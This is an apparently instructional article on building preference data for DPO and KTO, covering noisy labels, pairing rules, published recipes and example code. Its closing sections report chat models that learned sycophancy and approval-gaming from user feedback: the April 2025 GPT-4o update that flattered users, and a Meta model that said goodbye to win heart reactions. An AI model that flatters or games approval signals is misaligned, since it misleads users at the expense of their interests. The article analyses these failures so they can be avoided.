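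$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Both formulas assume that labels flip at random, that every pair is equally likely to be flipped, and that the developer knows the flip rate, which must be below 50%. Under those assumptions, the robust loss averaged over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. This average gives weight 1 − ε to the robust loss for a correct label and weight ε to the robust loss for a flipped one. The terms in ℓ(−*m*) cancel, leaving ℓ(*m*).

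In the example with a true preference of 80% and an observed 68%, ordinary DPO trains the model toward 68%. The robust loss trains it toward (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), which is the true 80%. Label smoothing moves the target further from the truth, to 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or about 61%, because it pulls the target toward 50%, as the noise already has. Smoothing does help when a pair has only one label, as in most datasets. Ordinary DPO can keep increasing the margin on such a pair without limit, but with smoothing at ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, which limits how much a single label, right or wrong, can change the model.

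The difference also appears in each pair's weight in the gradient. Smoothing subtracts ε from the ordinary weight, and the robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. At ε = 0.1 the weights are:

| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Label-smoothed | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.622 | 0.522 | 0.747 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.278 | 0.503 |
| 3.0 | 0.047 | −0.053 | 0.172 |

At a margin of 3, label smoothing reduces the margin. The robust loss keeps increasing it, however large it becomes, so a developer who uses this loss should track how far the model has moved from its reference and stop early. Getting ε wrong is also risky. If the true error rate is 20% and the developer enters 30%, the robust loss's target becomes (0.68 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6), or 95%, instead of 80%.

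Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large, a small model, to write positive film reviews. Training on clean data gave an average reward of 0.99. When they randomly flipped 40% of the labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 after 1,000 steps, label smoothing 0.83 and the robust loss 0.99. These conditions were close to ideal for the robust loss, since the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. On Anthropic's public dialogue data, with ε set to 0.1, ordinary DPO improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 46%, smoothing by 39% and the robust loss by 51%. Ordinary DPO is therefore a reasonable default at moderate noise, and smoothing does not always improve on it.

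Noise also increases the amount of data a team needs. In the same analysis, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO does on clean data, where ε is the flip rate. The multiple is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

The formula can help a team decide how many raters should judge each pair. With a 20% error rate and one judgement per pair, the team needs 2.8 times as many judgements as it would with perfect raters. Taking the majority of three judgements lowers the error rate to about 10%, so the team needs only 1.6 times as many pairs, but 4.8 times as many judgements. If errors are random and new prompts are cheap, labelling more pairs once is better value than labelling fewer pairs three times. Some pairs still need several raters, because the team can't estimate ε without them.

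### When noise does the most damage

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) explains why some datasets tolerate wrong labels and others don't. It analyses how often a model trained on noisy pairs orders new pairs correctly, which depends on how the model represents the data internally. If examples with opposite preferences form tight groups that are far apart, accuracy stays near perfect until the flip rate comes close to 50%, given enough data. If the groups overlap, accuracy starts to fall at a much lower flip rate, and the number of examples needed grows with the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

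They checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on two sets of statements about an AI's behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make a certain kind of trade. The distance between the two groups within each set was 5.1 for the first set and 18.3 for the second, and the model tolerated more noise on the second. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better in both sets and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less.

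The theory covers single-token answers and early training, and it measures how correctly the model ranks two answers rather than how well it writes. It still suggests a low-compute check before training, in which a team runs its chosen and rejected responses through the starting model, averages the internal representations of each group, and measures how far apart the averages are. Im and Li recommend a noise-aware loss when the separation is poor.

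None of these corrections helps with errors that most raters share. If people tend to choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one, the flip rate for those pairs may exceed 50% even when the average for the whole dataset is 20%. A model trained with either modified loss, or with ordinary DPO, would then learn the wrong order. Better labels are the only remedy, which is a good reason to pay for expert checks before working on the choice of loss.

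Some methods estimate each rater's reliability instead of assuming one error rate for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models with a separate reliability parameter for each rater, so that an erratic rater's labels count as weaker evidence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability, infers the most likely true label and then selects preferences for training. It reports better results than widely used RLHF baselines.

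These methods need rater IDs and items that several people judged. They also assume that each item has one true label, so a careful rater from a small minority can look careless. A single reliability score cannot show that someone is excellent on medical questions and poor on code. Some people also submit false ratings on purpose, so a team that collects ratings from the public should limit how much any one person or coordinated group can contribute.

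## Turning ratings into chosen and rejected pairs

To turn ratings into preference pairs, a team has to make sure the scores are comparable, decide how large a difference counts as a preference, and select among the possible pairs. Each pair requires two scored responses to the same prompt. Logs from a live chatbot often contain only one response per prompt, and those records need either a second response or a different training method.

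### Preparing the scores

The team first groups its records by the full logged context, including any documents that a search tool added. Differences in small details, such as the current date in a system prompt, will separate records that belong together. If a detail cannot affect the answer, the team can replace it with a placeholder before grouping.

Next, the team corrects for strict and lenient raters. Suppose a lenient rater, whose scores average 4.5, gives response E a 4, and a strict rater, whose scores average 2.5, gives response F a 3. E's raw score is 1 point higher. After the team subtracts each rater's average, E has −0.5 and F has +0.5, so F is 1 point higher.

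This correction assumes that both raters saw responses of similar quality. A rater who received mostly bad responses will look strict, so the team should assign responses to raters at random. A rater's average is also unreliable if it is based on only a few scores. If the same people scored every response in a group, the correction changes nothing, because it subtracts the same amount from each response's score.

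The team then averages the scores for each response. In this example, three people each scored four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |

Four responses give six possible pairs. With a minimum gap of 1, four of them survive:

| Pair | Gap | Raters who agree | Keep? |
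|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 2.67 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| A over C | 2.00 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| B over D | 2.00 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| B over C | 1.33 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| A over B | 0.67 | 2 of 3, one tie | No |
| C over D | 0.67 | 1 of 3, two ties | No |

Exact ties have to be removed because any label for them would be arbitrary. The minimum gap also removes near-ties. The last two rows show a weakness of averages. The gaps are equal, but two raters preferred A to B, while one rater accounts for the whole difference between C and D. Teams that keep the individual scores can also require most raters to agree on the order.

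The right minimum gap between the chosen and rejected scores depends on how many people rated each response. Suppose one person's score typically differs by 0.7 points from the average that many raters would give. The difference between two single scores then has a typical error of about 1 point, so a gap of 1 could easily be chance. Averaging three raters per response reduces that error to 0.57, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.31. A minimum gap of 1 is reasonable with three raters, but with one score per response the minimum should probably be 2.

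### Choosing among the pairs

Keeping all four surviving pairs trains the model to favour A and B over C and D, but not on the order within each half. Keeping only the pair with the best and worst responses leaves A over D. This pair is the least likely to have a wrong label, but the differences between its responses may be crude, and the ratings of B and C are unused.

Lowering the minimum gap to 0.5 would bring back the other two pairs, A over B and C over D. Training on A over B could teach the model the difference between a good answer and a very good one, but the evidence for that preference is weaker, and near-identical responses can cause problems in training. C over D would make a poor answer the chosen one. A team can prevent that by setting a minimum score for chosen responses. With a minimum score of 4, only the three pairs in which A is chosen would remain.

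The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of responses, from 6 pairs for four responses to 45 for ten. Because DPO averages its loss over pairs, a prompt with ten responses could count as much as 45 prompts with two, so the team should cap the pairs per prompt. It should also limit how often any one response appears, or the model may fit the quirks of a few texts. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. For each prompt, they kept the four pairs with the largest gaps and used each response at most twice. The four remaining pairs in the example already meet both limits.

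The lengths of the two responses in a pair also need checking. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open Japanese models, describes removing pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. If A, B, C and D had 420, 260, 240 and 300 tokens, this rule would remove the pair A over C, because A is 1.75 times as long as C.

A limit on the length ratio doesn't balance a dataset by itself. If every chosen response were 1.4 times as long as its rejected partner, every pair would pass and the model could still learn that longer is better. The team should also count how often the chosen response is the longer one. If the share is far above half, it can drop some of those pairs, starting with the ones that have the smallest rating gaps. This can also remove useful pairs, because some long answers are better because they are complete.

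The following function applies these rules to one group of responses. With the lengths above, it returns A over D, B over D and B over C.

```python
from itertools import combinations

def make_pairs(group, min_gap=1.0, max_ratio=1.5, max_uses=2, max_pairs=4):
    """group: responses to one context, each with id, score and length."""
    candidates = []
    for a, b in combinations(group, 2):
        chosen, rejected = (a, b) if a["score"] > b["score"] else (b, a)
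        gap = chosen["score"] - rejected["score"]
        short, long = sorted([a["length"], b["length"]])
        if gap >= min_gap and long <= max_ratio * short:
            candidates.append((gap, chosen["id"], rejected["id"]))

    pairs, uses = [], {}
    for gap, c, r in sorted(candidates, reverse=True):
        if len(pairs) == max_pairs:
            break
        if uses.get(c, 0) < max_uses and uses.get(r, 0) < max_uses:
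            pairs.append((c, r))
            uses[c] = uses.get(c, 0) + 1
            uses[r] = uses.get(r, 0) + 1
    return pairs
```

The team should also remove duplicates across the whole dataset, including prompts that differ only in spelling or punctuation. Otherwise, a question that thousands of users ask would dominate training. If the same two responses appear in several records, the team should merge their ratings before averaging, so that the file doesn't contain one pair with A chosen over B and another with B chosen over A.

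Finally, the team should split the data into training and test sets by prompt, so that all pairs from one prompt go in the same set. If A over D is in the training set and B over D is in the test set, the model has already trained on D as a rejected response, and its test accuracy will look too high. Near-duplicate prompts should also go in the same set.

### Documented recipes

Several recent technical reports give exact pairing rules, although most of the scores come from a model acting as judge. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese lab TeleAI trained models of up to 115 billion parameters. For each prompt, the lab collected one response from each of several strong models and several responses from its own latest models. Automatic checks scored tasks such as mathematics and code, and a model judge scored open-ended answers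 from 0 to 10.

The chosen response had to have the highest score for its prompt and at least 8 points. If several responses tied, the team favoured one from its own models. Rejected responses came only from its own models, so that training would target errors those models make. The chosen response had to outscore the rejected one by at least 2 points, because the judge's scores were too unstable for smaller differences to mean much. The team randomly selected up to four pairs per prompt, which produced 98,273 pairs. It repeated the process for three rounds, each time with new responses from the latest model.

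For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues sampled all four responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the team paired the best with the worst. It kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. If several responses shared the lowest score, the team could use two of them as rejected responses. For safety prompts, which the judge scored from 1 to 5, the best response had to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point.

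These rules work only when the samples vary enough. For one set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 2,251 usable pairs when it reasoned briefly and 478 when it reasoned at length, probably because its four answers more often deserved the same score after longer reasoning. A team that samples from a strong model can expect many prompts to yield no usable pairs.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes preference data built from human experts' judgements. Over about a year, seven scholars built Arabic and English data for a model that follows Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. They asked questions, read answers from three models side by side, and labelled each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one answer was unacceptable, an expert wrote, edited or approved a better one. The team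 then paired good answers with unacceptable ones, which gave 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts.

| Recipe | Source of scores | Chosen | Rejected | Minimum gap | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, TeleChat | Model judge (0–10) or automatic checks | Highest score, at least 8 | Own models only | 2 | 4 pairs per prompt |
| Liu and colleagues, LLM-jp-4 | Model judge (1–10) | Best of 4, above 6 | Worst of 4 | 2 | Length ratio of 1.5 |
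| Sencar and colleagues | Experts, three labels | Expert-authored in 91% of pairs | Unacceptable | From unacceptable to at least acceptable | 2.4 pairs per prompt on average |
| Yu and colleagues | Model judge with a checklist | Nearly full marks on essentials | Clear failure on an essential point | Set by experiment | 4 pairs per prompt, each response twice |

Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 2 is 0.8 for TeleChat and 0.9 for LLM-jp-4, close to the minimum of 1 in the worked example. TeleChat's floor of 8 converts to 4.2, so A would qualify as a chosen response and B would not. These conversions are rough because people and model judges use scales differently.

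Expert-written answers are the most expensive option in the table, and they had mixed results when tested. Sencar and colleagues first added about 2,800 expert-curated answers to the SFT stage of a 4-billion-parameter model. In blind comparisons, senior scholars from the project preferred the new model in 51.3% of judgements and the original in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs at the DPO stage gave a much closer result, 28.0% against 20.9%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.166).

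That doesn't show the pairs were useless. They made up under 3% of the DPO data, their chosen responses largely repeated what the model had already seen in SFT, and the three assessors barely agreed on this comparison (a kappa of 0.036). A team with a small budget for expert writing should probably still use the answers for SFT first.

The basis of the score matters too. Yu and colleagues built pairs from responses sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model. Pairs based on the outcome alone lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8, while pairs based on a checklist written for each question raised it to 82.7. If only the outcome is scored, an answer that reaches the right result through bad reasoning can still be labeled as chosen. A thumbs-up for a response that happened to solve the user's problem may have the same weakness.

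### Why answers to different prompts can't form a pair

A company may have a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no prompt with both a liked and a disliked response. Pairing a liked response to one prompt with a disliked response to another is invalid even if every rating is accurate, as a small example shows.

Suppose a recipe question has two possible answers with rewards of 5 and 4, and a legal question has two with rewards of 2 and 1. The reference model gives every answer a probability of 50%. With a beta of 1, the best possible model gives the better answer to each question a probability of 73% and the worse answer 27%. The implied reward, which is the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the original 50%, is 0.38 for the better answers and −0.62 for the worse ones.

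Suppose one user saw the recipe answer with reward 4 and liked it, while another saw the legal answer with reward 2 and disliked it. Both reactions make sense because the recipe answer has the higher reward. If the team pairs the two answers, the margin under the best possible model is −0.62 − 0.38, or −1. DPO therefore treats that model's ranking of the pair as wrong and gives the pair a high weight of 0.73. The update moves the model toward the worse recipe and away from the better legal answer.

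The error comes from the term β log Z(*x*), which doesn't cancel when the two answers have different prompts. It is 4.62 for the recipe question and 1.62 for the legal one. The difference of 3 reflects how much easier it is to please someone who wants a recipe, but comparing across prompts wrongly counts it as a difference between the answers.

### When only one response has a rating

One valid option is to sample a new response to the same context and have someone judge it against the logged one. This judgment is needed even when a user disliked the logged response, because a second attempt at a hard prompt may contain the same mistake. Sampling several responses and showing the judge the most promising one makes a usable pair more likely. A liked response also needs to be judged against the new sample, which may be just as good.

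The second judge also needs the information the user had. A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was wrong, that it ignored something the user had said earlier, or that the user disliked a correct answer. If the second judge disagrees with the user, the case is worth examining, and the team should not simply keep whichever verdict produces a pair.

A second option is to have a person rewrite the bad response. If the editor fixes only the fault, the two versions differ mainly in what the model should learn. A complete rewrite may be a better answer, but it also changes the length, tone and layout, any of which the model could learn instead. Sencar and colleagues let their experts either refine a usable answer or start again, and the experts typically started again when an answer had basic errors of fact or reasoning. Rewriting takes more work than judging, so it suits a small number of serious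 or recurring failures.

The remaining option is to keep the single ratings and change the training method.

### Training on single ratings with KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) for data in which each response has only a good-or-bad label. The method's name comes from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In DPO, the rejected response in each pair serves as that reference point. KTO replaces it with an average over the model's own responses:

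$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *r* is the change in the response's log-probability since training began, and *z*₀ is the average change over responses that the model now writes. The loss for one rated response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

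The loss falls when a good response gains more likelihood than the reference point *z*₀, which is the average gain, and when a bad response gains less. If training raises a good response by making a whole style of answer more likely, *z*₀ rises too and the loss barely changes.

Computing *z*₀ exactly would require new samples at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They match each prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log-probability changes, and replace a negative result with zero. The mismatched pairs are harmless because the estimate only sets a shared baseline and passes no gradient to the model.

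KTO also weights surprising labels differently from DPO. The table compares the weight each method gives an example as the model's agreement with its label varies. Agreement is the margin for DPO, while for KTO it is β(*r* − *z*₀) for a good response and β(*z*₀ − *r*) for a bad one.

| Agreement with the label | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| −0.5 | 0.235 | 0.622 |
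| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.378 |
| 3.0 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

When a label strongly contradicts what the model has learned, DPO makes its largest updates and KTO makes almost none. KTO therefore limits the damage from a misclick, but it may never correct the model when the label is right. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

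To balance the two classes, λ_D weights each good example and λ_U weights each bad one. The paper recommends making the total weight of the good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 9,000 thumbs up, 1,000 thumbs down and λ_D set to 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. If preventing bad outputs matters more than improving good ones, a higher λ_U may work better.

Scores from 1 to 5 need a cut-off between good and bad before the responses can be paired. A team could treat 4 and 5 as good and 1 and 2 as bad, leave out the 3s, and give the extreme scores more weight.

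In the paper's tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% on school mathematics problems after DPO and 53.5% after KTO with the same data. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one response per prompt, which left no pairs. On another dataset, KTO with one response per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons against reference answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO with full pairs. The error ranges of these two results overlap, but KTO used 72% less data.

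These results make KTO a credible choice for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with some reservations. The models tested are old, and the researchers made their single labels by splitting up preference datasets, so a "bad" response was the one that lost its comparison. Real ratings also depend on the question, the user's mood and who bothers to click. KTO has no second response to the same prompt that could cancel these influences, so if users dislike every answer about tax, it will train the model against the good ones too.

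The paper recommends KTO for responses already labeled good or bad, especially if one label is much more common. According to the paper, DPO will probably work better for genuine pairs with little noise and few contradictions. The best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times higher than for DPO, so a team switching from DPO will usually need to raise it.

### Better chosen responses or a bigger gap

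A team with a limited budget can pay for better chosen responses or for a clearer contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Two studies that started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, seem to conflict on which is the better investment.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst. They then varied one side of the pair at a time and measured results on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7. On the larger of their two datasets, the scores were:

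| Quality of the varied response | Varying the chosen one (rejected always the worst) | Varying the rejected one (chosen always the best) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | – |

Improving the chosen response added almost 11 points to the score, while changing the rejected one moved it by about 3. In a further test, improving both responses while keeping the gap between them roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

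Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses can be enough to improve a model. They took chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, without using a judge. The 3-billion model was about as good as the model being trained. DPO on these pairs raised that model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0.

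Chosen responses from a weaker model also helped. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.4 points below the model being trained, but using its answers as the chosen responses and a still smaller model's as the rejected ones raised the trained model's score by 2.1 points.

A simpler experiment shows the mechanism. A small Llama model initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three headings chosen over two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs where both answers had three headings barely changed the average.

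Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones, but their own formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss explains how DPO can overshoot:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_c and π_r are the distributions that produced the chosen and rejected responses. With a beta of 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. A kind of response that is 1.5 times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones becomes about 58 times as likely relative to one equally common in both. Because the result depends on the ratio, the model can go well beyond the chosen data. This is welcome for accuracy, but a small preference for headings, emojis or apologies can grow in the same way.

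The two studies' findings are closer than they seem. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from Qwen models of different sizes and found that results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, then levelled off. The gaps that Pan and colleagues compared may all have been past that point, although we can't convert between the two studies' scales to check.

The measured effect of chosen-response quality also depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, Geng's weakest chosen responses led to a score of 15.8 and those from the 3-billion-parameter model led to 36.1, so quality had a large effect there too. Across all 11 benchmarks, the scores were much closer, at 59.3 and 63.4.

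The value of the chosen responses also depends on the model being trained. When Pan's team paired excellent fixed answers with rejected ones from the current model, DPO scored 37.6 and plain SFT on the same answers scored 35.8, so most of the gain came from imitation. Geng's team found that SFT on weak answers made models worse, while DPO on pairs of weak answers made them better. A team should therefore make sure the model learns to write the chosen answers when they are better than its own. Otherwise, the model has to learn from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

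A larger gap does not guarantee improvement. Pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with those from the 14-billion or 32-billion version lowered the trained model's average score below its starting point. Geng and colleagues suspect that training made good answers less likely, because both responses in each pair were much stronger than the model's own and both lost probability.

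Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, look at what the gap consists of. Two responses may differ in correctness, which the model should learn, and in a hundred matters of style, which it should not. Their measure divides the useful difference by the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}$$

Here Δ*r* is the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model, Δ*e* is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and Δ*p* is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. When Δ*r* = 1, a pair with Δ*e* = 100 and Δ*p* = 20 scores about five times as high as one with Δ*e* = 500 and Δ*p* = 100.

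Across their training runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. The table shows results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Training pairs | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2 |
| Both responses from the model itself, labelled by a reward model | 22.8 |
| One response each from Gemma and Mistral, labelled by a reward model | 20.0 |
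| The same responses, with Gemma's always chosen | 10.3 |
| Gemma and Mistral, re-paired for the highest DCRM | 24.5 |

In the fourth row, always choosing Gemma's answer left the trained model worse than before, even though Gemma is the stronger model on average. A larger Llama model barely changed. Gemma's answers contained more emojis, and the trained models began using more of them too. The re-paired data in the last row drew on several responses per model, so part of its lead comes from having more responses to choose from.

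This result seems to contradict Geng's success with always choosing the larger model's response. One likely reason is that Geng's pairs came from models in the same family, which write alike, so size was one of the few consistent differences between them. Geng's labels were also better. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, while the reward model favoured Gemma's answer in only about 70%. The studies trained different models, so neither explanation is certain.

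A team working from human ratings should draw both responses in a pair from the same model, preferably the one it is about to train, and let people decide which is better. The source of a response then can't reveal its label. When expert-written answers are paired with model answers, style gives the label away, because every chosen response has a human style and every rejected one has a machine style. To avoid this, a team can use the expert answers for SFT and build its DPO pairs from the resulting model's responses.

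## Training on what users approve of

A thumbs-up records that one user liked a response at that moment. The user may not yet have run the code, sent the message or followed the advice. They may be unable to tell whether a factual claim is true, and they can't see that a booking failed in the background. People also click for reasons that have little to do with the answer, such as gratitude at the end of a long conversation.

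Training on these clicks favours anything that makes a click more likely, including accuracy and clarity but also praise, agreement and a warm farewell. A model is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. Praise is easier to produce than a correct answer to a hard question, so a model may learn it sooner.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this gap between approval and benefit in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges in which the assistant might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Users gave these exchanges a thumbs-up more often than they did the average conversation. Some people who had sent messages written by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like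 "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and they note that some people may truly want to defer to the assistant. Such exchanges are also concentrated in personal topics like relationships, where users may give higher ratings regardless of what the answer says.

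*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and that these users often hold extreme opinions. Average thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings therefore reflect the views of a small, self-selected group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure happened in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates its chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, where several reward signals score each response. For one GPT-4o update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also changed how the model handled memory and more recent data.

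The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid reply wins 0.84 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply wins 0.75 to 0.60. Changing the weight alone reverses the order, at about 36%.

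OpenAI's offline tests looked good before the launch. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested people liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

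The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs signal probably contributed, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, but its share of the effect is unknown because it was not isolated from the other changes.

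### Optimising for love reactions

An experiment at Meta gives a better estimate of the effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight user approval had in training. Their signal of approval was the "love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can add to a response. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one.

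The researchers first trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the reward model had enough positive cases to learn from. They then combined this reward model with separate ones for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using iterative best-of-N sampling. For each prompt, the Llama model generated four responses, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest reward, then repeated the process. They also penalised the Llama model for moving too far from its starting point.

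| Version | Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Love reactions rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to about 19%.

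Han and colleagues report that the aggressive version's helpfulness fell by 16%, but reward scores have no natural zero, so a percentage change means little. A win rate is a better measure of scale. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that the baseline's response would win about 56% of comparisons.

The extra goodbyes arose because people often add a heart as they leave, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version began ending conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, but their responses stayed about the same length. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

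The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

DPO would avoid part of the goodbye problem if a person compared two responses to the same prompt, because both would come at the same point in the conversation. But if farewells were still twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, their relative odds would rise by a factor of about 1,000 at a beta of 0.1, according to the formula for the DPO optimum in the previous section. Real training runs stop well short of that optimum, but a team should still count such phrases in both the chosen and rejected responses before training.

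### Biases in thumbs and emoji

A second Meta team had similar problems while developing AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Each version went through supervised fine-tuning, a small amount of DPO, and then online reinforcement learning. The team first used online DPO for the reinforcement learning stage and later switched to GRPO, which uses the scores of all the responses sampled for a prompt.

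The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. The team also trained models to predict what users would do, such as click a thumb button or write another message within ten minutes. It found four biases that made these predictions unsafe to optimise directly. The last column of the table covers whether DPO pairs would help, assuming a person compares two responses to the same prompt.

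| What users do | What the prediction model learns | Would same-prompt pairs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question, then give it to the final answer | Long answers are better than questions | Only if the person values a good question |
| Click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common | Flattery and farewells are good | Partly |
| Give more positive ratings in some uses than others, for example romantic role-play and image generation | The type of request predicts the score | Yes |
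| Click because they were already pleased | The mood of earlier messages predicts the score | Mostly |

Paired comparisons help most with biases that come from the situation, and less when people prefer a flattering response to a candid one even after seeing both.

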